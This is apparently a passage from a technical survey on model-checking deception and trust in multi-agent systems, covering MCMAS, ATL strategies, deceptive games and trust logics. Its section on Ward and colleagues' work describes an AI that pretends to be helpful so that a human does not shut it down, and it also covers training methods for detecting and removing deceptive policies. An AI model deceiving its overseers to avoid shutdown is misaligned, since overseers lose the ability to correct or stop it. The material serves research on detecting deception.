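The check took about 0.05 seconds per formula on a 1.2 GHz computer, including 0.045 seconds to build the model. It used about 4.5 megabytes of memory and about 1,000 diagram nodes. Raimondi and Lomuscio put the size of the model at about 4 million, but this is a rough upper estimate. They multiply the numbers of local states and actions to get about 2,000 combinations, then square that to allow for the relations between them. Far fewer states are reachable. SAIL's version of the example, which has no faulty receiver, has 18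 reachable states.

Anyone who wants to repeat the check should not copy the code printed with it, because ISPL has changed since. The grammar for version 1.2.2 has no K̂ operator either, but one can write (2) with the built-in proposition GreenStates, which is true when an agent is in a correct state:

```
AG(recack -> K(Sender, Receiver.GreenStates ->
     (K(Receiver,bit0) or K(Receiver,bit1))));
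```

### Modelling errors

The two honest inspectors pass "no lie succeeds" because they never lie. They would pass however gullible the owner was, so the result is no evidence about him. A formula passes vacuously when nothing in the model puts it to the test, and any formula of the form "if … then" can do so. The remedy is to check separately that the situation can occur, by testing the claim that it never does. Here the claim is that she never says "sound" while believing the pump is faulty:

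```
AG(!(said_sound and K(Inspector, gaugeok -> !s)));
```

This passes for the honest inspectors, who never tell that lie, and fails for the other two, who can. EF can't be used here to check whether the lie can occur, because a formula passes only if it is true in every reachable state, and no run leads to this lie once the gauge has read "sound". The simpler formula "AG(!said_faulty);" passes for the inspector who always says "sound", so the second half of her honesty formula tests nothing.

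A formula about the owner's beliefs is also meaningless when he can rule out every state that fits his assumptions. The ISPL formula `AG(!K(Owner, !(gaugeok and reportok)));` checks that this never happens, and it holds in all four systems.

Missing behaviours are harder to notice, because the checker can't detect what the modeller left out. The first two rows of the results table differ by one condition under InitStates, and that condition changes two of the four results. A modeller who adds that condition without thinking, because gauges normally work, will report that the inspector is truthful.

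If no evolution line applies, ISPL also leaves the agent's local state unchanged without a warning. If the modeller forgets the line that sets "heard" to "faulty", the file still parses and the model still has 12 reachable states, but the owner no longer notices when the inspector says "faulty". He forms no belief about the pump in w2 and w4, so two of the four failures of formula 3 disappear. Checking that the owner receives what the inspector sends would expose the mistake, using the formula "AG(said_faulty -> K(Owner, said_faulty));".

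When several evolution lines apply at once, MCMAS by default treats them as alternatives and carries out one. Under the SingleAssignment setting, it carries out all the lines that update different variables. SAIL gives a small model in which the same formula is true under the default and false under SingleAssignment. The setting doesn't affect the pump model because no agent in it ever has more than one line that applies.

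Fairness conditions need similar care. They make the checker ignore runs in which some condition does not keep recurring. In SAIL's bit transmission example, the sender eventually learns that the receiver knows the bit, but only because a fairness condition prevents the channel from blocking messages forever. That assumption is reasonable for a channel, but a similar one would be bad for an inspector with a duty to report faults. If a fairness condition makes her speak eventually, the checker ignores the runs in which she stays silent, and those are the runs it should find.

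An agent may also know too much because the model is too regular. Gammie and van der Meyden, who wrote the model checker MCK, found that "the sensor reads 3 or more" did not capture everything a moving robot knows about reaching a certain region. The modelled robot moved forward at every step, so it could work out its position by counting its observations. The result changed when they let the robot sometimes stay where it was.

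The same thing happens when a hearer knows the liar's protocol. Since the protocol determines which states are reachable, every agent reasons as if it had read every other agent's program. If the inspector always says "sound", and the owner trusts the gauge but makes no assumption about her, he still considers both w1 and w7 possible after hearing "sound" and forms no opinion about the pump. He avoids being deceived only because he knows she would have said "sound" whatever the gauge read. Formulas 3 and 4 therefore pass, although she lies whenever the gauge reads "faulty".

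If an inspector always reports the opposite of the gauge reading, an owner who hears "sound" concludes that the gauge read "faulty", so her lies are as informative as honest reports. If he instead assumes that she reports accurately, no reachable state fits his assumption, so he believes every statement.

A model can represent an owner who does not know whether the inspector is honest by giving the inspector another variable, such as "kind : {honest, liar};", and making her protocol depend on it. If InitStates leaves this variable open, the honest worlds become reachable. The owner can then no longer decode the inspector's lies, and he can assume without contradiction that she is honest. The original model is right if the protocol is public, as it is for many security protocols.

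### Which checker to use

MCMAS suits questions about agents that follow protocols over many steps. It also has operators for expressing what a group of agents can bring about by its choice of actions. SAIL lists MCMAS among the software packages it actively maintains and gives 1.3.0 as the latest public release.

MCK is the better choice when the result depends on what agents remember. The program's home page, *Model Checking Knowledge* (University of New South Wales), lists several ways to define knowledge: by what an agent observes now, by its current observation together with a clock, or by everything it has observed so far (perfect recall). Suppose an inspector says "sound" immediately if the gauge reads "sound", but one step later if it reads "faulty". An owner who goes only by the current message learns nothing about the reading. An owner with a clock knows the reading after the first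 step, because he can tell whether the message is late, but no longer knows it after the second step, when he has the message in either case. An owner with perfect recall still knows the reading then, because he remembers whether the message was late.

In MCMAS, the modeller would have to add variables to record the time or past messages. This may also be necessary in MCK when several agents need perfect recall, because as of 2020 MCK supported perfect recall only for models with a single agent.

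Checkers for dynamic epistemic logic are more direct when lies are treated as events, as in the previous section. The user describes an initial situation and a series of announcements, and needs no protocol. DEMO, an older checker of this kind, lists every world explicitly. This makes small examples easy to inspect, but Gattinger (2018) notes in *New Directions in Model Checking Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that explicit checkers can only deal with small models. *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues, 2015) introduced SMCDEL, which uses binary decision diagrams instead.

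An input file for SMCDEL can be very short. The example in jrclogic's *SMCDEL*, the project's code repository, models three children who may have muddy foreheads. It contains three propositions, a list of which ones each child can see, and a query for the states in which Alice knows whether she is muddy after someone announces that at least one child is. The query returns two states. In one, only Alice is muddy, so she sees two clean foreheads and concludes that her own is muddy. In the other, no child is muddy, and the queried formula counts as true because nobody could make the announcement truthfully.

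A file that specifies only who sees what can express knowledge but not false belief, so it cannot represent a successful lie. To model one, a user has to use SMCDEL as a library in the programming language Haskell. Hackage's *smcdel* (2024) lists version 1.3.0, whose modules include one for models outside S5 and an example based on the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has a false belief about where an object is. The modules also include a version of DEMO for S5, so a user can run small examples in both SMCDEL and DEMO and compare the results.

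## Checking whether an agent can gain by deceiving

The honesty formula tests what an agent says under its protocol. An inspector who may send either message fails it, but that doesn't show whether she could deliberately mislead the owner or would have any reason to. Checking what she can bring about requires a new operator, and checking whether she would gain from it requires payoffs.

### What the inspector can bring about

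The operator comes from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which extends CTL. In ATL, as *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) explains, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the group of agents A has a joint strategy to enforce γ. For a single agent, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F φ means that i has a strategy that makes φ true at some point, whatever the other agents do. "The inspector can bring about a false belief about the pump in the owner" is therefore

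⟨⟨I⟩⟩F((B_O s ∧ ¬s) ∨ (B_O ¬s ∧ s)).

Suppose the gauge is fallible, the inspector may send either message, and the owner assumes that the gauge is right and that she reports its reading accurately. In each of the four initial states, one of her two messages misleads him. That message is "faulty" if the pump is sound and "sound" if it is faulty. If a strategy can be any rule that assigns an action to each state, the formula is true in all four states.

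But the inspector cannot follow this rule, because she does not see the pump. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) therefore allows only uniform strategies, in which an agent takes the same action whenever it has the same information. Under a uniform strategy, the inspector must send the same message after a "sound" reading whether the pump is sound or faulty.

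Requiring only that the strategy be uniform is too weak. If the pump is sound and the gauge reads "sound", always saying "faulty" is a uniform strategy that misleads the owner. But the inspector cannot know that it will, because the pump could be faulty despite the reading, and then the same message would inform the owner correctly. The strategy should therefore be required to succeed from every state that the inspector cannot distinguish from the actual one. With this requirement, the formula is false in all four initial states.

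Putting K_I in front of the formula does not have the same effect, because K_I⟨⟨I⟩⟩F φ requires only that some strategy succeeds in each state she considers possible, and it can be a different strategy in each. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) describes this problem in ATEL, the first version of ATL with knowledge, which simply added K_i to the existing operators. An agent in ATEL may have a winning strategy without knowing it or being able to apply it.

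The inspector can, however, reliably mislead the owner about the gauge, by always reporting the opposite of what it reads.

| Requirement on her strategy | Can she give him a false belief about the pump? | About the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| uniform, succeeds from the actual state | yes | yes |
| uniform, succeeds from every state she considers possible | no | yes |

With a perfect gauge, all the answers would be "yes". A better gauge makes an inspector more effective at deceiving as well as more useful when honest.

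Searching for uniform strategies takes a lot of computation, and no algorithm can decide every case if agents also remember everything they have observed. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) suggests first looking for a strategy that may depend on the whole state, which takes much less computation. If an inspector who saw everything could not mislead the owner, the real one cannot either. But if the search finds a strategy, the real inspector may lack the information to use it, as with the pump. The same paper notes that uniform strategies were never a central concern of MCMAS, so users should find out which kind of strategy their checker looks for.

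These checks still evaluate the owner's knowledge over every state the protocol allows, so he cannot decode the inspector's lies as he could if he knew her strategy. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) includes each agent's strategy in the system's state, so formulas can express what an agent would know if it also knew another agent's strategy.

### Certain success and success with probability one

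The operator ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ requires a strategy to succeed against everything the other agents might do, but a deceiver may accept a strategy that succeeds against only some of it. In *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, Kulkarni and Fu (2021) studied games in which player 1 tries to reach a goal and player 2 tries to prevent it. Player 2 does not know about some of player 1's actions until player 1 uses them. Kulkarni and Fu model this as a hypergame, which represents the game as each player perceives it.

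Their smallest example has four states. In state s2, player 2 chooses whether to move to s1 or s3. From s1, player 1 can reach the goal with a secret action. From s3, she can only go back to s2. If player 2 knew about the secret action, he would always choose s3, and player 1 would never win. Since he does not know about it, both moves look safe to him.

Player 1 still cannot be certain of winning, because player 2 might happen to choose s3 every time. Kulkarni and Fu prove that, in general, player 1 can be certain of winning only from positions where she could have won without deception. This is because any move that is safe for player 2 in the true game also looks safe when player 2 underestimates player 1, so player 2 may choose safe moves every time by luck.

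Deception can help player 1 if she only has to win with probability one. Kulkarni and Fu assume that player 2 has some chance of choosing each move that looks safe to him. If he chooses s1 half the time, the chance that he still hasn't chosen it after ten visits to s2 is 1 in 1,024, and it shrinks with each further visit. Player 1 has to keep her action secret until he chooses s1. If she used it in s3, he would see it and choose s3 from then on.

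They also tested a game of capture the flag on a 5 × 5 grid, in which the attacker can secretly jump over walls and cut through fences. The table shows the number of states from which the attacker can win.

| Attacker's goal | States in the game | Wins without deception | Certain to win with deception | Wins with probability one with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture both flags in any order | 6,388 | 6,133 | 6,133 | 6,370 |
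| Capture them in a fixed order without colliding with the defender | 4,880 | 4,724 | 4,724 | 4,868 |

Deception lets the attacker win from 237 of the 255 states (93%) where it would otherwise lose in the first game, and from 144 of 156 (92%) in the second. These gains depend on the defender choosing at random. A defender program that always takes the first safe-looking move on a fixed list might never make the mistake the attacker needs.

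A check with ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ would show no benefit from deception in either game, because ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ requires certain success. The honesty formula would not reveal a problem either, because the attacker never asserts anything.

### Liar's Dice with a coin

An agent can also gain on average by deceiving, even if the deception is never sure to work. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Liar's Dice that uses a coin instead of dice. Players a and b each stake one euro, a on heads and b on tails. Player a tosses the coin, looks at it without showing b, and announces "heads" or "tails". If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds a second euro, and b can pass or challenge. If he passes, she wins his euro. If he challenges, he also adds a second euro and they look at the coin. She wins two euros if it shows heads and loses two if it shows tails.

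The matrix gives a's average winnings per round in euros. Player b loses whatever a wins.

| Strategy of a | b always passes | b always challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Be honest | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always say the opposite | 0 | −3/2 |
| Always say "tails" | −1 | −1 |

For example, if a is honest and b always challenges, a wins two euros on heads and loses one on tails, an average gain of 1/2 euro. The last two strategies do worse than always saying "heads", whatever b does, so a should ignore them.

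Suppose that with probability p, a says "heads" regardless of the coin, and that she is otherwise honest. On average, b then loses p if he passes and (1 − p)/2 if he challenges. He chooses whichever is smaller, so a does best by making them equal, which gives p = 1/3. She should therefore always say "heads" when the coin lands heads, and lie one third of the time when it lands tails. The same reasoning for b shows that he should challenge two thirds of the time. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and a wins 1/3 of a euro per round on average.

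Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state that agent a would win only 1/6 of a euro by being honest while b plays his equilibrium strategy, but their matrix gives (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3, the same as her equilibrium winnings. Agent a therefore gains nothing by lying as long as b keeps challenging two thirds of the time. Lying benefits her because it gives b a reason to challenge, and she wins more when he challenges a true announcement. If b knew that she was always honest, he would pass every time she said "heads", and her average winnings would fall to 0. A check that compared lying with honesty while holding the opponent's strategy fixed could miss this benefit.

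Agent a's average also depends on her private information. If she cannot look at the coin, she does best by always saying "heads", b does best by always challenging, and a's average is again 0.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also modelled the game in DEMO. After an announcement, b does not know how the coin landed and knows that he does not know. He has no false belief in any of the possible games, even when a has lied, so they conclude that a does not mislead him. Both players know that a may say anything that improves her payoff, whereas in public life people usually assume that speakers follow the rule "only speak the truth".

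DEMO could not have found a false belief here, because the model treats an announcement only as a change in the stakes. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues themselves call this too crude, since a rational b would judge how probable the claim is. At the equilibrium, a says "heads" truthfully in 1/2 of all rounds and falsely in 1/6, so the announcement is true 3/4 of the time and should raise b's probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. They propose adding probabilities to the logic, but note that someone would still have to supply them, because the logic does not determine how often a should lie.

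### Defining belief by what an agent does

Another approach infers beliefs from the players' choices. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, represent a game as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and what each agent observes before deciding. On their definition, an agent believes φ if

1. it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and
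2. it would have acted differently if it had known that φ was false.

Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters when agents try to influence one another's behaviour.

In Liar's Dice, b would pass if he knew the coin showed heads and challenge if he knew it showed tails. On this definition, he believes "heads" whenever he passes after a's announcement. Player a lies in 1/6 of rounds, and b passes in a third of those rounds. So b has a false belief in 1/18 of all rounds, whereas DEMO found no false beliefs.

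The main example is a war game. A signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which, but the target T does not. S defends or retreats, then T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T attacks only if S retreats. The table compares two policies for S.

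| Policy of S | S's payoff if strong | S's payoff if weak | S's average | T's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

S does better by always defending, and T still does best by not attacking a defender, since 90% of defenders are strong. T therefore acts as it would if it knew that S was strong, but would attack if it knew that S was weak. By the definition, T believes that S is strong, and this belief is false when S is weak.

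### Defining intention by the alternatives

In the earlier sections, the modeller stipulates what an agent intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

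Suppose the inspector earns a commission if the owner buys the pump, and she tells him it is sound when it is faulty. She intended him to buy it, because an accurate report would suit her just as well if he were certain to buy it anyway.

Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. For example, someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. The full definition of intention therefore considers sets of outcomes, and excludes any outcome that the agent did not need as a reason. Ward and colleagues give one definition based on the agent's own view of the world and another based only on its behaviour. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility, but a real program may not meet these conditions.

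For the war game, the 2023 paper combines belief and intention in a definition of deception. S deceives T about φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

If T were guaranteed not to attack, S would earn 3 from the honest policy whether strong or weak, so S would no longer need to defend when weak. S therefore intends T not to attack. T falsely believes that a weak S is strong, and S does not believe this, so all three conditions hold. The intention test also specifies which alternative to compare the deceiver's action with, something Sakama and colleagues only sketched.

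The definition excludes two kinds of accident. In the first, a submarine honestly signals a minefield's location to another submarine, which misreads the signal because of noise. The sender did not intend the course the other submarine then takes, so condition 1 fails. In the second, a tennis umpire who is right 99% of the time mistakenly calls a ball in and convinces a player. The umpire believes the call, so condition 3 fails.

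Inferring beliefs from behaviour gives some odd results. In the war game, S observes its own strength, but because it defends whether it is strong or weak, it counts as having no belief about its strength. If defending means "I am strong", S fails the honesty formula even when it is strong and the message is true. When S is weak, the message counts as bullshit rather than a lie, because S does not believe that it is weak. The definition of deception still works, since condition 3 only requires that S not believe φ, but one cannot simply use this notion of belief in the formulas for honesty and lying.

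Under acceptance, caution also counts as belief. An owner who thinks there is a 10% chance that his pump is faulty may have it repaired to be safe. He counts as believing that it is faulty, because he acts as though he knew it was and would not have it repaired if he knew it was sound. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, and that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise than a yes-or-no one.

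### Removing the incentive

An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intention. Its main example is an AI system that is equally likely to share a human's aims or to oppose them. The AI decides whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. An AI with opposing aims gets a payoff of −9 if it refuses to help and the human shuts it down, but 9 if it pretends to be helpful and the human leaves it running.

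Roughly, agent A has an incentive to deceive agent B about a fact if A influences B's decision only because B cannot observe that fact, and B would decide differently if it could. Ward and colleagues prove that no agent has an incentive to signal a fact, or, therefore, to deceive about it, when the other agent observes that fact before every decision. For the pump, this would mean letting the owner see its condition himself. Showing him only the gauge would stop the inspector from gaining by misreporting the reading, but the gauge could still mislead him.

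This definition is broader than the 2023 one and includes an AI that misleads a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. Its result can also depend on which equilibrium the modeller examines. In the shutdown game, an AI that always helps reveals nothing to the human about its aims, so the human's average payoff is 0 whether the human shuts down every AI or none. The AI gains by pretending in the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse because the human in that equilibrium chooses not to shut it down.

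### Checking a policy for deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns the three-part definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli) into an algorithm. For every possible outcome of the chance events, the algorithm works out whether S intends T's decision, whether each agent believes φ, and whether φ is true. It reports the policy as deceptive if all the conditions for deception hold for at least one outcome.

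They used the check while training S in two small games, the war game and a betting game. In the betting game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a number to T, who bets on what S saw. S usually gains if T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number instead (with 0 following 2).

| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, optimal reward | deceptive, optimal reward |
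| Ignore S's influence on T during training | honest, best honest reward | not deceptive, but S learns nothing useful |
| Reject policies that fail the check | honest, best honest reward | honest, best honest reward |

Ignoring S's influence on T removes S's reasons both to deceive T and to inform it. In the number game, S can earn a reward only by influencing T, so ignoring that influence leaves S with no reward to learn from. Rejecting deceptive policies avoids this problem, but has to start from a policy already known to be safe.

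Sahbane and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, T's policy is fixed, and the best policies are easy to find by hand. Checking every case may be impossible in larger games. Fixing T's policy is also a limitation, because in Liar's Dice the benefit of lying shows up only when the opponent can adapt.

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether to keep the intention condition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) draws on Ward and colleagues' work but leaves intention out, because it is unclear whether intentions are useful to attribute to these models. *AI Deception* (2025) instead counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This criterion is easier to test, but it could count an honest inspector as deceptive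 if she earns a commission and her gauge often misses faults. *AI Deception* accepts that definitions based on intention remain essential in some cases, such as when an agent has explicitly adversarial goals.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two families of language models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour looked deceptive although the mechanism proposed to explain it was absent. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is closer to what the intention condition requires. Shkolnikov adds that even this result does not establish that the model is an agent in the deception.

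The belief condition is also hard to apply to language models. It depends on what an agent would do if it knew that φ was false, and the obvious way to test this is to tell the model that φ is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the model then answers differently, it may be because it has taken on a new role rather than because it previously believed φ.

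## Checking trust between agents

The owner in the pump model believes what the inspector tells him because the modeller has him assume that she reports her gauge reading accurately and that the gauge is right. These assumptions amount to trusting her to be sincere (she says what she believes) and competent (what she believes about the pump is true). Once trust is written as a formula, a model checker can test where in the model he trusts her and whether she deserves it.

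### From an assertion to a belief

Suppose the owner has heard "sound". He comes to believe that the pump is sound if he has these three beliefs:

1. B_O say_I s (she said it)
2. B_O(say_I s → B_I s) (she is sincere)
3. B_O(B_I s → s) (she is competent)

By axiom K, the first two beliefs give B_O B_I s, and adding the third gives B_O s. A second set of beliefs, with ¬s in place of s, covers the message "faulty". Without the third belief, he learns only her opinion, and without the second he learns nothing from her message, however expert he thinks she is.

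Robert Demolombe's logics of trust define trust in a source's sincerity or competence as beliefs of this kind, so the step from assertion to belief needs no extra axiom. Churn-Jung Liau instead gives trust its own operator and adds the axiom that if i believes j has told it φ, and trusts j's judgement on φ, then i believes φ. This is more compact, but when the trust is misplaced, the formula doesn't show whether j lied or was mistaken. *Quantitative Group Trust* (Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki, 2022) also mentions a graded approach, in which the degree of trust is the strength of the truster's belief that the other agent is sincere.

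The pump model shows what happens when one or both of the owner's beliefs about the inspector are false. Here "competent" means that the inspector's belief about the pump is true, whatever that belief is.

| Worlds | "She is sincere" | "She is competent" | Owner's belief about the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w8 | true | true | true |
| w4, w5 | true | false | false |
| w2, w7 | false | true | false |
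| w3, w6 | false | false | true |

A lie relies on the owner's belief that she is sincere. But it misleads him about the pump only if he is right that she is competent, as in w2 and w7. In w3 and w6 he is wrong about both her sincerity and her competence, so he ends up with a true belief about the pump.

Other kinds of deception depend on different beliefs. When the inspector truthfully reports the reading of a gauge she knows is stuck, the owner correctly believes she is sincere but wrongly trusts the gauge. Augustine's second speaker, who tells the truth in order to be disbelieved, exploits his listener's belief that he is insincere.

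### Trust as an operator of its own

The temporal trust logic TCTL, like Liau's logic, does not define trust by beliefs. It adds to CTL the formula T(i, j, φ), which means that agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ. Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, in *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, give its semantics using an extended interpreted system. Each agent's local state contains a list with one entry for every agent, which records how it currently regards that agent. State v is accessible from state w for i's trust in j if

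- the system can reach v from w, and
- i's entry for j is the same in v as in w.

T(i, j, φ) is then true at w exactly when φ is false at w and true at every other accessible state. The condition that φ be false at w follows Singh's principle that trust in something is complete, and no longer active, once it has come about.

The trust operator suits a promise better than a report on a fixed fact, because it concerns what an agent brings about. In the initial states of the pump model, T(O, I, s) is never true, because a sound pump leaves nothing to bring about and a faulty pump stays faulty. A more useful content is h, "the inspector has sent a message that matches her reading", which is false at the start and becomes true if she reports honestly.

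When the owner's entry for the inspector never changes, T(O, I, h) is true if her protocol makes her honest. It is false if she may send either message, because one of the two possible next states from each initial state then contains a lie. With a constant entry, the operator's value therefore depends on how she will actually behave, even when the owner cannot foresee it.

Suppose the owner's entry for the inspector starts at 1 and drops to 0 if he hears "faulty", because he dislikes bad news. In the initial state where the pump is sound and the gauge reads "sound", the inspector can move the system to w1 by reporting honestly or to w2 by lying. The owner's entry changes in w2, so the operator T excludes that state. The only other accessible state is w1, where h is true. T(O, I, h) is therefore true even though the inspector is free to lie.

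The operator checks only whether entries are equal, not which value they have. An owner whose entry for an honest inspector is always 0 therefore counts as trusting her just as much as one whose entry is always 1. A modeller who wants 0 to mean distrust has to add a separate condition on the entry.

Drawel and colleagues identify another problem, which arises when one trust formula contains another. In TCTL,

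T(i, j, φ) → T(i, j, ¬T(i, j, φ))

is always true. If i trusts j about φ, then φ is true in all the other accessible states. Trust in φ is therefore no longer active in any of them, so ¬T(i, j, φ) is true there and false in the current state. That is exactly what the definition requires for i to trust j to bring about ¬T(i, j, φ). To avoid this paradox, their revised logic, BT, drops the condition that φ be false in the current state. The price is that every agent trusts every other about tautologies, which they consider less important in practice.

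Under both versions, trust can also hold because there is nothing to test. Once the inspector has sent her message, the pump model stays in its current state and no other state is accessible. T(O, I, s) is therefore true in w5 to w8, so the owner counts as trusting the inspector to turn a faulty pump into a sound one.

### Groups, go-betweens and degrees

BT has three operators for trust that involves more than two agents.

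| Operator | States in which φ must be true | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trusts j | those accessible to at least one member | each member trusts j |
| Distributed trust in j | those accessible to all members | the members pool what they have |
| Propagated trust in j | those at the end of a chain of trust links from i to j | i trusts j through others |

Bentahar and colleagues illustrate distributed trust with physicians who each have limited experience of a radiologist but can judge the radiologist's work better as a group. They illustrate propagated trust with a patient who relies on a radiologist because the patient's own physician recommended one.

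In BT, a group can count as having distributed trust in j to bring about a contradiction. This happens when one member trusts j about φ, another trusts j about ¬φ, and no state is accessible to both. GTL, the logic in *Quantitative Group Trust*, prevents this by requiring at least one accessible state besides the current one. The requirement also removes the owner's empty trust in w5 to w8.

Propagated trust raises a different problem in BT, which is meant to satisfy the rule that if i trusts j to bring it about that j trusts k about φ, then i has propagated trust in k about φ. The rule can fail because BT's definition counts chains through any agents, and a chain through an unrelated agent can lead to a state where φ is false. GTL names the chain in the formula, so a check can cover only the physician's recommendation. In either logic, the patient may never have dealt with the radiologist,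 and if the physician's trust is misplaced, the patient's will be too.

GTL also measures degrees of trust, as does an earlier extension of TCTL by Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*. The degree is the number of accessible states where φ is true divided by the number of all accessible states, leaving out the current one. For example, their formula

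¬EF T_c^≥0.95(buyer, seller, ¬payment, deliver)

means that the buyer can never trust the seller to a degree of 0.95 or more to deliver without payment.

These degrees are proportions of states, not probabilities. If the inspector may send either message and the owner's entry for her is constant, his trust in an honest report is 1/2, because one of the two later states is honest. It stays 1/2 whether she lies in every second inspection or one in a million. If the modeller records three wordings of the lie as separate states, it falls to 1/4, even though her behaviour has not changed. Anyone setting a threshold such as 0.95 therefore has to consider how finely the model divides its states.

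*Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) introduces TCTLC, a further extension with operators for trust, the public commitments discussed earlier, and their fulfilment. In such a logic, one can ask whether the owner trusts the inspector to keep a commitment to report faults.

### A medical protocol in MCMAS

MCMAS-T, the tool for TCTL, extends MCMAS. Drawel and colleagues also extended MCMAS to check graded trust, and tested their algorithm on a protocol for diagnosing and treating breast cancer. The agents include a patient, a physician and a radiologist, and the formulas describe how much they trust one another at different stages.

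| Agents | Reachable states | Time (seconds) | Memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 0.098 | 10 |
| 12 | 361 | 1.114 | 16 |
| 18 | 6,859 | 26.13 | 45 |
| 24 | 117,325 | 1,614.5 | 48 |
| 30 | about 2 million | 57,646 | 65 |

With 30 agents the check took 16 hours, and with more agents it timed out. Drawel and colleagues still consider this performance acceptable for finding design errors. All the formulas they tested were true, so the experiment shows how the method scales but not whether it would expose misplaced trust. They could have tested that by checking a variant in which the radiologist sometimes files a false report.

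For BT, Drawel and colleagues instead translated the model and formulas into ordinary CTL and passed them to NuSMV, a general model checker. The translation represents each trust link as a path through an extra, specially marked state. On a protocol for ordering goods, this method checked a model with 66 agents and about 2.4 × 10^15 states in 1,841 seconds (about half an hour). The two protocols differ, so the times can't be used to compare the tools directly.

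One of the formulas in that test was

EF ET(Group, Seller, EF DeliverGoods),

where ET is the operator for "everyone trusts". It asks for very little of the seller. The outer EF requires only one reachable state in which the group trusts the seller, and the inner EF requires only that delivery remain possible. A seller who often keeps the money without delivering could pass.

### Trust as probabilistic belief

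*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) returns to trust based on beliefs, but makes the beliefs probabilistic. Its logic, PRTL*, draws on a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone that distinguishes trust in another agent's ability to do a task (competence) from trust in its willingness to do it (disposition). Almost any inspector is able to report honestly, and the doubt is about whether she is willing to.

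Each agent has goals, which are lasting attitudes, and one current intention, which determines how it acts. Other agents cannot see either, so the model gives each agent initial probabilities for the others' goals and intentions. The agent updates these by Bayes' rule as it observes the others' actions.

The main example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, and then either shares, leaving each with 20, or keeps everything. Alice is either "active" and invests with probability 0.9, or "passive" and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an "opportunist", who always keeps everything, or an "investor", who wants a lasting relationship and shares if his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7.

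Bob starts with a probability of 2/3 that she is active. If she invests, this rises to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7,

which is above 0.7, so an investor will share. One could use the same kind of condition to model a patient deceiver, for instance an inspector who lies only once she is confident that the owner trusts her.

Alice has now invested and wants to know how far she can trust Bob to share. She thinks he is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. PRTL* distinguishes between his legal intentions, those open to him, and his possible intentions, those he might adopt given his goals and beliefs. In this example, competence trust uses the highest probability of sharing under any legal intention, and disposition trust uses the lowest under any possible intention. Both average these probabilities according to Alice's beliefs about which situation she is in.

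| Measure | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Alice's belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

PRTL* formulas compare these averages with a bound. The formula "Alice trusts Bob's willingness to share to a degree of at least 1/2" is true, but it is false if the bound is raised to 0.6.

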